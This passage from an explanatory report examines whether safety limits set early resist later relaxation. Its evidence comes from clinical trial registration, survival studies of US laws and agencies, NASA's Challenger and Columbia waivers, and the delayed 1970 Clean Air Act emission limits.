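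The laboratory evidence therefore does not settle whether gradual erosion is harder to notice. Either way, it makes sense for an agency that wants to guard against gradual erosion to compare this year's readings with the original limit instead of with last year's readings.

### Clinical trials

Clinical trials test early criteria under more realistic conditions, because money and careers depend on the results. Researchers usually measure several outcomes, such as heart attacks, strokes, deaths and blood pressure. The primary outcome is the one they say they will judge the treatment by. If they choose it after seeing the results, they can pick whichever outcome looks best.

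Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 percent of the time. If they choose one primary outcome in advance, the drug has a 5 percent chance of appearing to have an effect. If they measure ten unrelated outcomes and may pick any of them afterwards, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The researchers have kept the 5 percent limit but relaxed the rule for which outcome counts.

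Trial registration is meant to prevent this. Researchers enter their plans, including the primary outcome, in a public registry such as the American site ClinicalTrials.gov before they know the results. Committing to a primary outcome is easy at that stage. Researchers have a reason to switch later if that outcome shows no benefit while another looks promising. The incentive can be strong because, as Tierney and colleagues note, studies that support their hypotheses are far more likely to be published.

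Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute supported between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit. The 25 published later, as registration became standard, were more likely to find no clear effect.

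One would expect this if registration stopped researchers from choosing favorable outcomes afterwards. If so, setting the criterion early withstood pressure to change it and kept some ineffective treatments from being counted as successes. The 57 percent also looks high compared with very large trials in general. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 such trials significantly favored the treatment on the primary outcome. At that rate, about 8 of the 30 early heart trials would have been positive instead of 17.

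But nobody randomly assigned trials to register, and much else in medicine changed around the same time. If patients in later trials were already receiving better care, a new drug had less room to improve their health. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first, so the early heart trials might have succeeded so often because the drugs were good. The comparison therefore supports early commitment but doesn't show how much of the change registration caused.

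Registration also does not by itself stop outcome switching, in which researchers register one primary outcome and report another as if they had planned it. A reviewer, editor or reader can detect the switch by comparing the registered plan with the published paper. If nobody does, the researchers have a favorable result that appears to have been planned, and readers may trust it more than they would an unregistered one.

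In the earlier worked example, others were certain to notice a broken promise. If the chance of discovery is only 50 percent, the firm that stood to lose 12 expects to lose 6, less than the 10 it would gain, so it breaks its promise. It keeps the promise only if the chance of discovery is above about 83 percent.

Tierney and colleagues cite a finding from management research that published articles are far more likely to report statistically significant results than unpublished dissertations on the same work. Its discoverers called this the "Chrysalis Effect". Some of the difference may be innocent, for example if reviewers ask for better analyses. But readers seldom compare the two versions, and a reader who sees only the article cannot tell an improvement from a convenient change. Readers of AI developers' safety frameworks have the same problem with the unannounced edits that Zhu found.

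Researchers can change their plans and still avoid this problem if they disclose the changes. Tierney and colleagues registered their plan for reanalyzing the day-care experiment after Ebersole had collected the data, and said so in the paper. Readers can give such an analysis less weight than a prediction made in advance. Levari and colleagues also disclosed how they decided when to stop recruiting. They set a minimum number of participants, continued until the end of the academic term, and did not analyze the data before then. Without such a rule, a researcher could keep checking the results and stop when they looked favorable.

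A water agency could do the same for the solvent limit by publishing the sampling method before the first test, requiring every later report to state any departure from it, and paying someone outside the factory to check the reports against the published method. The outside check is the part most likely to lose its funding, because it will seem to find nothing in the years when the factory complies easily.

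## Statistical studies of how long laws and rules last

A law may face pressure for decades, far longer than the few hours of a laboratory session. Political scientists have followed hundreds of American laws, agencies and regulations over such periods to learn how long each one lasted and why. They did not compare safety limits by how early they were adopted, so their results don't directly test the advice to set thresholds early. But the results are relevant to whether rules become harder to change as they age, and whether requiring more people to agree to a change helps rules last.

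### Measuring how long something lasts

A simple average of the laws' lifetimes would be misleading because many of the laws are still in force. If a study ends in 1997, a law passed in 1995 has lasted two years so far, and its full lifetime is unknown. Leaving out such laws would make lifetimes look too short, because many of the laws that have already ended did so early. Counting the surviving laws as having ended in 1997 would also understate how long laws last.

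Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, solves this by working one year at a time. The hazard rate is the share of laws in force at the start of a year that end during it. The law from 1995 counts as a survivor for two years and then drops out of the calculation.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, applied the method to 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. The government had terminated 251 of them by the end of 1997 (59 percent, although the article's figure is 62). The data contain 6,550 observations, one for each year that each agency existed, so the average risk of termination was about 3.8 percent a year. If every agency faced that risk every year, half would be gone after about 18 years.

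To find out what raised or lowered the risk, Lewis used a Cox model, which has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …).

Here h(t) is an agency's hazard at age t, and h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that all agencies share. Each x describes the agency or its circumstances. For example, one x is 1 if Congress created the agency by statute and 0 if the executive branch created it. Lewis estimated its coefficient, b, at −0.73. Since e^(−0.73) is about 0.48, an agency created by statute had roughly half the hazard of an otherwise similar agency of the same age.

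This fits the argument about veto players, because ending a statutory agency requires legislation, while a president can end some other agencies alone. But Congress may write statutes mainly for agencies that already have broad support, and that support would then explain part of the difference.

The hazard was also about two-thirds higher when the president belonged to a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the presidency, and more than tripled when that unified control had passed from the party that created the agency to its rival. Cox models assume that every agency will eventually end, which may not be true, so Lewis repeated the analysis as if the surviving agencies had lasted another 10, 30, 50 or 100 years. The effects of fixed features, such as having a statute, became smaller but remained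 statistically significant.

An agency's rules can outlast it. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it lost its identity, even if some of its staff and functions survived. In the scoring scheme, a similar change might affect which body can amend a limit without changing the limit itself.

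### Age and selection

Many scholars believed that agencies become less likely to be abolished as they age. Theodore Lowi wrote that "the longer agencies survive, the more likely they are to continue to survive". Carpenter and Lewis (2004) write in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that nobody had tested this belief properly. Lewis's Cox model could not test it either, because it compares agencies of the same age and does not estimate the baseline hazard h₀(t), which describes how the risk of abolition changes with age. Lewis tried several ways of estimating the shape of that baseline, but the results were inconclusive.

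Even if the risk of repeal did fall as rules aged, the reason would be unclear. Suppose a country adopts 100 rules, and each rule's risk of repeal stays the same from year to year. Fifty are fragile and face a 20 percent risk each year, while the other 50 are sturdy and face a 2 percent risk.

| Time since adoption | Fragile rules left | Sturdy rules left | Average hazard in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
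| 0 years | 50 | 50 | 11% |
| 5 years | 16.4 | 45.2 | 6.8% |
| 10 years | 5.4 | 40.9 | 4.1% |
| 20 years | 0.6 | 33.4 | 2.3% |

The average hazard falls from 11 percent to about 4 percent in ten years because most of the fragile rules have gone, although no rule has grown stronger. A rule picked at random has a 50 percent chance of being sturdy at the start and an 88 percent chance if picked from the survivors ten years later. A rule's long survival is therefore good evidence that it is sturdy, but weak evidence that age made it sturdy.

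The way researchers collect their cases can make this problem worse. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, and found only 27 terminations among 421 agencies. Lewis pointed out that this sample left out every agency created after 1923 and terminated before 1973. In the example above, a researcher who listed the rules only in year 0 and year 50 would likewise miss any rule adopted and repealed in between.

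Two of the studies found that the risk of repeal or termination rises at first and then falls. Ragusa (2010), in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, took a list of landmark US laws enacted from 1951 to 2006 and recorded when Congress formally repealed at least one provision of each. The risk rose until about ten years after enactment and then fell steadily. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies' risk of termination peaked at about five years. They argue that politicians rarely terminate a very new agency because termination is costly and hard to reverse, and they first want to learn how the agency performs.

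The early rise in the hazard is more informative than the later fall. If every law's risk stayed constant, sorting could only lower the average hazard, as it does in the table. The rise therefore suggests that the risk to at least some laws grows during their first years, possibly because opponents learn or win elections, or because costs begin to appear. The later fall could come from sorting, entrenchment or both.

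This fits poorly with the idea that a limit gains protection simply by being on the books. A landmark law that first burdened people ten years after it passed would do so at about the age when, in Ragusa's data, Congress was most likely to repeal part of such a law. But if such burdens caused the peak in repeals, the peak might come later for a law that took longer to burden anyone.

Comparing policies that barely passed with policies that barely failed can reduce the selection problem. Proposals that win 50.5 percent of a vote are probably about as popular as those that win 49.5 percent, so later differences between them should come mostly from the result of the vote. *How long do policy changes matter* uses this approach with referendums. A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that had barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had barely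 failed. Many of the failed proposals passed in the first years or decades after the vote, but after that the gap closed more slowly.

Passing a policy therefore made a difference of about 40 percentage points a hundred years later. That is a good reason to adopt a limit while adoption is still possible, and in the earlier worked example, acting early made firms more willing to sign. But the comparison is between winning and losing a vote, so it doesn't show whether the timing of the vote matters. Sorting could also explain why the effect fades more slowly in later decades, since the least stable policies would have changed by then.

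### Politics at enactment and afterwards

The studies disagree about whether compromise makes a law last. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examined which significant laws Congress later amended. It found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones, which could entrench the policies they wanted. In a later project report, Maltzman and Shipan again found that Congress amended laws sooner if they had passed under divided government, when different parties control the presidency and at least part of Congress. But Ragusa, who studied repeals, found that laws passed under divided government lasted longer, although the difference appeared only when the study followed laws for long enough.

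Both results can be true, because amendment and repeal are different events. A compromise may contain vague or clumsy provisions that both parties later want to fix, and it may also have supporters in both parties who will block its repeal. If this explains the results, a broad coalition would protect a safety limit from repeal but leave its measuring rule and start date open to change, and people can relax those parts without attracting much notice.

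The chance of repeal also depends on who holds power later. Ragusa estimated that later divided government reduced the hazard of repeal by 25 percent, and that the hazard was 20 percent lower if the party that enacted the law still controlled at least one chamber. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, studied major repeals from 1877 to 2012 and found that they were most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had spent a long time out of power.

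The two conditions reinforced each other. When the Republicans took both chambers in 1995 after decades mostly in the minority, a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity would have raised the probability of repeal by 208 percent, according to the model. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity had no effect. The Republicans later repealed several New Deal statutes, even though these laws were about sixty years old.

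A long lead time therefore gives opponents more chances to repeal a limit before it binds. Suppose each two-year Congress has a 10 percent chance of bringing in a united majority hostile to the limit. A limit that binds two years after enactment has a 10 percent chance of facing such a majority before then, and one that binds after ten years has about a 41 percent chance. The hostile majority may not bother to repeal a limit that does not yet burden its supporters, but it can do so before any firm has bought equipment or any group has organized to defend the limit.

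Long laws are also more likely to be repealed, at least by Ragusa's measure, which counts the loss of even a minor provision as a repeal. In 2010 Ragusa guessed that the new US health care law contained about 1,300 provisions. The estimated chance that Congress would repeal at least one of them was 52 percent in the next Congress if Republicans won only the House, and 69 percent in the following Congress if they won unified control in 2012. These figures were high mainly because the law was so long. The attempt to repeal the whole law failed in 2017, but the loss of a minor tax-reporting requirement would have counted as a repeal. A short statute with a single safety limit has fewer provisions that Congress could repeal, but repealing just one could end the limit.

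Maltzman and Shipan add that people who expect Congress to revise a law soon have less reason to invest in complying with it, which is another example of time inconsistency. In a country where power often changes hands, a limit that takes effect far in the future may fail because firms have seen earlier limits revised.

### How often agencies revise their rules

Most safety limits are in regulations, not statutes, and agencies often change regulations. In *Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017), Wagner, West and colleagues traced every revision of 183 rules, going back to the mid-1970s. The rules came from four programs at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

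| Program | Original rules | Revised at least once |
|---|---|---|
| EPA standards for toxic air pollutants | 81 | 67 (83%) |
| EPA rules on testing chemicals | 21 | 21 (100%) |
| OSHA workplace health and safety standards | 40 | 22 (55%) |
| FCC broadcasting rules | 41 | 23 (56%) |

Overall, the agencies revised 73 percent of the rules, issuing 462 revisions. The study did not use survival analysis, so this percentage is not a hazard rate. A steady risk of about 12 percent a year would produce it if every rule had been in force for ten years, but the risk would be only about 6 percent a year if every rule had been in force for twenty. The total also does not show whether agencies revise young rules more often than old ones.

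The study does report that agencies often began revising rules before the rules took effect. In theory, relaxations should cluster around the time a limit starts to cost firms money. Early revisions are consistent with that, but agencies may also be correcting mistakes in the text, which firms are likely to find as they prepare to comply.

OSHA's revisions provide clearer evidence of relaxation. About 22 percent were administrative stays, which suspend all or part of a rule, and another 10 percent were extensions. Under the scoring scheme, staying a safety requirement or extending a compliance deadline would count as relaxing the start date. OSHA issued 18 of its 20 stays without the formal public comment procedure. Only about a third of revisions across the four programs went through that procedure, so people who would have defended the original rule may have learned of the change too late.

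More than 99 percent of the revisions occurred outside the formal reviews that presidents and Congress had ordered. Agencies most often cited their own reasons for a change, followed by informal pressure and formal petitions from interest groups. Wagner and colleagues relied on the agencies' published explanations, which probably understate political pressure. Courts prompted fewer revisions but contributed to changes in four of the six OSHA and FCC rules that the researchers studied in depth. Maltzman and Shipan likewise found that court decisions affected whether Congress amended a law.

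These results weaken the objection that scheduled reviews make limits easier to relax. In these programs, firms could already ask for changes at any time, and agencies often agreed, so a fixed review date would have given firms little extra opportunity. It might have helped the limit's defenders if the agency had announced the date and invited everyone to comment.

Changes of president seemed to matter less for revisions than for the survival of agencies. Wagner and colleagues found no jump in OSHA revisions in the two years after a new administration took office. But they counted only revisions that went through public comment, and there were never more than a few of these in a year, so a moderate effect would have been hard to see.

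### Stringency and the binding point

Maltzman and Shipan counted a law as changed whether Congress had strengthened or weakened it. By that measure, a law such as the Clean Air Act, which Congress has amended in both directions, would look less durable than a weak law that Congress never amended because everyone ignored it.

*Dynamic Rulemaking* describes important changes that a simple count would weigh the same as a corrected typing error. In a rule on concrete construction, OSHA changed "should" to "shall" and called it a correction, although the change apparently turned advice into a requirement. In a rule on solvent cleaning, EPA exempted a whole group of users from a federal permit program without first inviting public comment. A simple count can also miss the combined effect of small changes. EPA revised one chemical testing rule five times in six years without the formal comment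 procedure, and although each round looked minor, together they changed the rule significantly.

To adapt these methods to safety limits, a researcher would have to read each revision and record which part of the limit it changed and whether it tightened or relaxed that part. The researcher could then treat the first relaxation as the end of the limit's life and record any tightening separately.

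A Cox model could measure time from when a limit begins to bind, as the ideal test requires, and include the years of lead time as one of its x terms. If the estimated b for lead time were −0.05 per year, a limit set ten years ahead would have about 36 percent less risk of relaxation, at any given time after it began to bind, than a similar limit set one year ahead. If b were close to zero, lead time would make little or no difference by itself. The researcher would also have to find limits that agencies or legislatures weakened or abandoned before they began to bind, because leaving them out would repeat Kaufman's mistake.

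## Accident investigations of limits eroded by repeated exceptions

Accident investigators sometimes find relaxations that never appeared in a rule's text, because they can collect internal memos and question witnesses under oath. One of the fullest records concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members. A presidential commission led by William Rogers found that NASA had for years made exceptions to one of its own design rules.

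### The booster joints

Two solid rocket boosters helped lift the shuttle. Each was a stack of steel cases filled with propellant, and each joint between the cases was sealed by two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, NASA required in a document dated June 30, 1977 that most shuttle systems be at least fail-safe, meaning that the shuttle could still end its mission safely after a failure.

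That September, a test showed that the joints opened slightly under pressure instead of closing, which could stop the second ring from sealing. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, doubted that the movement mattered, and the basic design did not change. In November 1980 NASA listed the joint as having a working backup, although it acknowledged in the same entry that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal at higher pressures.

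After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that they could not count on the second ring. On December 17 they reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle. The joint now openly broke the fail-safe rule, so NASA had to redesign it, stop flying or grant an exception. A headquarters official signed a waiver on March 28, 1983, about a week before the sixth flight, which left the 1977 rule unchanged. Two NASA managers told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official denied this.

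Meanwhile, hot gas was damaging the rings, which neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected to happen at all.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | Gas eroded a first ring by 0.053 inch | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the third flight |
| 10th, February 1984 | Gas eroded first rings in two joints | NASA accepted that some erosion might happen again |
| 15th, January 1985 | Gas got past several first rings, and heat reached a second ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but "acceptable" |
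| 17th, April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inch, and the second ring lost 0.032 inch | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

After the tenth flight, NASA in effect replaced the original standard, which allowed no erosion, with a limit that allowed a great deal. Thiokol had calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inch, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inch missing still sealed, which left a margin of 0.005 inch. By the 17th flight, the predicted maximum for the nozzle joints was 0.070 inch, and the actual erosion was more than twice that.

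A launch constraint is a formal bar on flying until someone solves a problem or shows that it will not recur. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed one on the nozzle joints in July 1985 and also had the authority to waive it. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell more senior managers about the constraint, but the Rogers Commission found that nobody did. Five days before Challenger's last flight, staff marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy later said was a mistake. The flight therefore went ahead with no recorded waiver. Marshall's records showed no similar constraint on the joints between the cases, and one of those joints failed.

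Marshall's managers noticed a sudden jump, recorded it and kept flying. Inattention can therefore explain only part of what happened, even if people overlook gradual erosion more easily than sudden changes.

### A temperature limit proposed the night before

Thiokol's engineers learned in early 1985 that cold O-rings sprang back slowly. In their tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. On January 27, 1986, with a forecast of about 26°F for the next morning's launch, they recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight.

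NASA had no launch limit for the temperature of the joints. It had a minimum of 40°F, but Mulloy said this applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, replied that the propellant was so massive that hours of extreme cold would barely change its average. No one disputed the 40°F minimum, but applying it to the propellant's average temperature made it useless for protecting the O-rings.

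Mulloy also objected to the timing. He told the Rogers Commission that the proposal created a new launch criterion "on the eve of launch" after 24 successful flights. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, said afterwards that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Damaged rings had held before, so nobody could prove that the launch wasn't ready.

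The managers had also looked only at flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found three incidents of damage in twenty flights at 66°F or warmer, and damage on all four flights at 63°F or colder.

Testimony from the launch director, Gene Thomas, is some evidence for setting limits early. He said that a 53°F limit belonged in the written launch criteria and that NASA would not have launched below it. But Thomas was speaking with hindsight, and written criteria did not always stop a launch. That same night, the weather in the area where ships were to recover the boosters was outside its limit, which was only advisory, and the shuttle program's manager decided to proceed.

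### Mistake or gamble

The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first suspected deliberate misconduct. She recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the commission's report gave the impression of "amoral, calculating managers". Her *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes a model in which such people break rules when they expect the gain to exceed the penalty, as the firm in the earlier worked example does.

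After years of archival research, Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Each time the rings came back damaged, engineers analyzed the damage, concluded that the joint was still safe and treated the next successful flight as confirmation. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", Vaughan wrote in a passage that the consultancy Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes. Vaughan was replying to the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, who had described the repeated flights as Russian roulette. Vaughan also blamed the confinement of knowledge to separate parts of the organization, as PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) notes.

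Much of the paperwork up to mid-1985 supports Vaughan's account. Thiokol and Marshall presented their erosion calculations at formal reviews, and in August 1985 they showed headquarters the whole history of the damage while still advising that it was safe to fly. People concealing a gamble would be unlikely to disclose this much. The official who signed the 1983 waiver remembered the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

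Other documents support the rival reading. The Rogers Commission found that NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine flights in 1985 had already strained its staff and equipment. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned the company in writing that a joint failure could kill people. In December, while its engineers were still working on a solution, the company asked NASA to close the erosion problem. The Thiokol manager who drafted the request testified that he did so "Because I was asked to do it". The commission found no pressure from outside NASA to launch, but it concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation to please a major customer.

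According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission held that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. That finding leaves open whether they knowingly gambled, as the popular story has it, or may have been sincerely mistaken. Some versions of Vaughan's account excuse the managers too much. The website Psych Safety, for example, summarizes her book as finding that no rules were broken, but Marshall broke the rule on reporting launch constraints. Most plausibly, years of sincere misjudgment made the risk look ordinary, and pressure then mattered more on the night before the launch, when Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

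The difference affects which remedies could work. Heavier penalties might deter a manager who knows that a flight is dangerous, but would do little to deter one who believes it is safe.

### Foam strikes on Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) also quotes a written limit: apart from material lost through normal heating, "No debris shall emanate from the critical zone of the External Tank".

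NASA broke this limit from the start. After the first flight, in 1981, it had to replace more than 300 of the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat. Foam loss was visible on 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. At first NASA recorded major losses as anomalies, which staff had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. After a large piece came off near the front of the tank in 1983, staff closed the anomaly by repairing the tiles, without addressing the cause of the foam loss. In March 1992 NASA first launched a shuttle with a debris anomaly still open, and later that year it called damage from another large piece an "accepted flight risk".

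In October 2002, foam from the same area hit one of the boosters. This time managers declined to classify the loss as an anomaly, so they did not have to resolve it before flying again. Instead they asked for a study, whose deadline slipped past Columbia's planned return. The investigators believed that the schedule for building the International Space Station influenced this choice. They later counted seven losses from this area in the 72 flights with clear enough pictures, or about 10 percent, whereas NASA's safety office had put the chance at 1 percent.

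Part of NASA's case for flying was that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. Steven Wallace, one of the investigators, called this kind of reasoning "success-based optimism" (The Washington Times, 2003). The record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because large pieces had come off this area on only six known earlier flights. If each such loss had a one in seven chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still be about a 40 percent chance that all six were harmless.

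Some of the caution that followed Challenger did not last. When debris hit the shuttle Atlantis in December 1988, mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera the next day. In 2003 managers chose not to have Columbia's crew inspect the shuttle and did not request pictures of it in orbit.

The main safety reform was incomplete from the beginning. The Rogers Commission had asked for a safety office that was independent of the programs it checked and had direct authority over safety across NASA. NASA created an office in July 1986, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that it lacked that authority and that safety staff still depended on other programs for money. Government auditors criticized this arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it. In 1996 NASA contracted out much of the responsibility for safety to a private company. By 1999 another review was warning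 that the shuttle program treated past success as a reason to accept more risk.

### Scores and timing

| Entry | Booster joints | Tank foam |
|---|---|---|
| Date set | June 1977 | Before the first flight in 1981 |
| Binding point | September 1977, when a test showed the joint opening | April 1981, when debris damaged the tiles |
| First relaxation | November 1980, when NASA listed a backup it could not verify | November 1981, when the shuttle flew again without a solution |
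| Part relaxed | Measuring rule, then consequence, by waiver in March 1983 | Consequence, by non-enforcement |
| Who relaxed it | NASA's own managers | NASA's own managers |
| Later restored | Not before the accident | Not before the accident |

NASA wrote both limits before any shuttle had flown, so they were early in that nobody yet knew the results they would apply to. But the joint rule was barely early by the main measure used here. Thiokol had held the contract since 1973, and the rule was less than three months old when a test showed that keeping it would probably require a redesign. The case is therefore little evidence of whether ten years of lead time would have helped. It shows that writing a rule before the first flight gives little protection if the people who want to fly can also grant the exceptions. The 53°F limit proposed as a replacement lasted only a few hours.

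### Devices that might have helped

A waiver that expires is one possible safeguard. Mulloy's waivers of the launch constraint each covered a single flight, but he renewed them every time. The rule that anomalies be resolved before the next launch also set a kind of deadline, and managers avoided it in 2002 by labeling the problem differently. Expiry probably helps only if someone other than the person who granted the waiver decides whether to renew it, and if the facts that triggered the limit can't be reclassified.

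An independent approver would address the first of these problems. In 2002 a task force proposed giving a separate safety body one of "three keys" needed to certify a launch, with NASA and its contractor holding the others. The Columbia investigators thought the plan was imperfect but considered independent checks vital. NASA had never had an independent body with the power to stop a launch, so the shuttle's history can't show that one would have worked.

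Thiokol had something close to a veto on the night before Challenger's launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, and for a couple of hours that advice was to wait. But an approver is not very independent when its income depends on the organization that wants to proceed. Thiokol depended on NASA for a contract originally estimated at $800 million, and it withdrew its objection.

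The same evening offers some support for placing the burden of proof on those who want to fly. The launch was in doubt while Thiokol had only to say that it was not satisfied, but its managers gave in once they felt they had to prove that the joint would fail. A fixed rule that set who had to prove what, and required the objection to be passed to the launch director whatever the outcome, would have been harder to reverse during a phone call.

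All of this evidence comes from studying failures. Schedule pressure did not override every limit, even at NASA. On January 27, hours before the argument about the O-rings, managers called off that day's launch because of high crosswinds. The investigation mentions this only briefly because nothing went wrong. The Columbia investigators also examined three organizations that manage high risks successfully, but three hand-picked cases are too few to show which safeguards made the difference.

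Erosion that does not end in disaster also goes uncounted. NASA had missed two of the six earlier large foam losses, and they were discovered only because the investigators ordered a review of old pictures after Columbia was lost.

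## Case history of vehicle emission limits

In 1970 the US Congress wrote the required cuts in car exhaust emissions, and their deadlines, into a statute. This gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) much less freedom than NASA's managers, who could waive the shuttle's design rules themselves. Carmakers who wanted more than a short delay had to persuade Congress. The industry has since faced other limits that agencies could change alone, so its history allows some comparison between limits amended by Congress and limits amended by agencies, and between long and short lead times.

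### The Clean Air Act of 1970

Car exhaust contains carbon monoxide, which is poisonous, and hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, which react in sunlight to form smog. The Clean Air Act amendments of December 31, 1970 required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90 percent from 1970 levels by model year 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent from 1971 levels by model year 1976. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, convert these cuts into limits of 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides.

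These standards were technology-forcing, meaning that no technology available at the time of enactment could meet them. Equitable Growth (2016) calls the Act probably the most famous American law of this kind. Congress also allowed EPA's administrator to suspend the limits for one year if carmakers could not meet them, as Vinsel describes in *Establishing the State of the Art*.

The Act set the first limits just under four years before they took legal effect, but the limits began to cost carmakers money sooner. Model year 1975 cars went on sale in the fall of 1974, and companies had to develop and test the equipment well before then. By 1972 they were asking for a suspension. The lead time before the limits began to impose costs was therefore no more than about two years.

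### How the deadline slipped

Carmakers were relying mainly on the catalytic converter, which removes pollutants from the exhaust after it leaves the engine. According to Time, their engineers complained that converters would fail long before the 50,000 miles of service the law required. In 1972, EPA's first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused to suspend the limits, and the companies sued.

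On February 10, 1973, in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, the D.C. Circuit sent EPA's refusal to delay the emission limits back to the agency. The court required EPA to show that its method of predicting what carmakers could achieve was reliable. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, this was especially important because wrongly refusing a delay could do more harm than wrongly granting one.

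The court's concern was reasonable, since a carmaker that missed the limit could not legally sell its cars. But the same reasoning favors delay at every deadline, because one more year of dirtier cars nearly always seems less harmful than closing a factory. The ruling also made EPA defend a forecast that depended on the companies' own research. Vinsel notes that a legal settlement had barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls since 1969, which left the agency little common knowledge to draw on.

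In EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (April 11, 1973), Ruckelshaus suspended the 1975 limits for a year and set interim limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons per mile in most of the country and 0.9 in California. That summer EPA also suspended the nitrogen oxide limit for a year.

Congress granted the next delay in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, and moved the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide deadlines to 1977. In March 1975 EPA postponed them for another year because tests suggested that converters produced a mist of sulfuric acid. President Gerald Ford had proposed national limits based on California's in January 1975, but on June 27 he asked Congress to keep the current limits until 1981 (White House, *Press Conference of Frank Zarb*, 1975).

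In a statement that day, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library (1975), the White House gave the converters' health risks and better fuel economy as reasons. It also promised to keep all the Act's enforcement, certification and inspection measures, so the proposal would have relaxed only the start date. A staff file in the same library, *Clean Air Act Amendments (2)*, shows that the White House had collected comments from American Motors, General Motors and Ford on a rival proposal in the House. By then the companies were already selling cars that met the interim limits. A freeze would have protected their existing investment and spared them the next one, as the lock-in argument predicts.

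The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 settled the dispute. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* notes that Congress kept the basic approach of the 1970 law, although carmakers and other industries had missed its standards. The table uses figures from Lee and colleagues, in grams per mile.

| Pollutant | Limit set in 1970 | Limit set in 1977 | When the original number took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
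| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 from 1975 | 0.41 from 1980 | 1980, five years late |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 from 1975 | 3.4 from 1981 | 1981, six years late |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 from 1976 | 1.0 from 1981 | 1994, eighteen years late |

### Two limits in one statute

The hydrocarbon and nitrogen oxide limits are about as close to a controlled comparison as this history offers. Both pollutants cause smog, and Congress set both limits on the same day, for the same companies, and could amend them in the same way. If anything, lead time favored the nitrogen oxide limit, because companies had an extra year to meet it. Yet Congress loosened the nitrogen oxide limit by a factor of 2.5, from a 90 percent cut to roughly a 75 percent cut, and left the hydrocarbon limit unchanged.

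The most likely reason is technical. A converter removes hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by combining them with oxygen, but it has to take oxygen away from nitrogen oxides. A three-way converter does both if the engine keeps its air-fuel mixture within a narrow range. Most 1975 cars had a simpler converter that could only add oxygen. Once production cars had three-way converters, they could meet even the original limits for 1976, including the one Congress had loosened.

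In 1990 Congress restored the earlier limit on nitrogen oxides. It required a 60 percent cut from 1990 levels by 1994, which lowered the limit from 1.0 to 0.4 grams per mile. The same law required a further 35 percent cut in hydrocarbons. In 1999 EPA adopted still stricter limits, which it phased in from 2004 to 2009.

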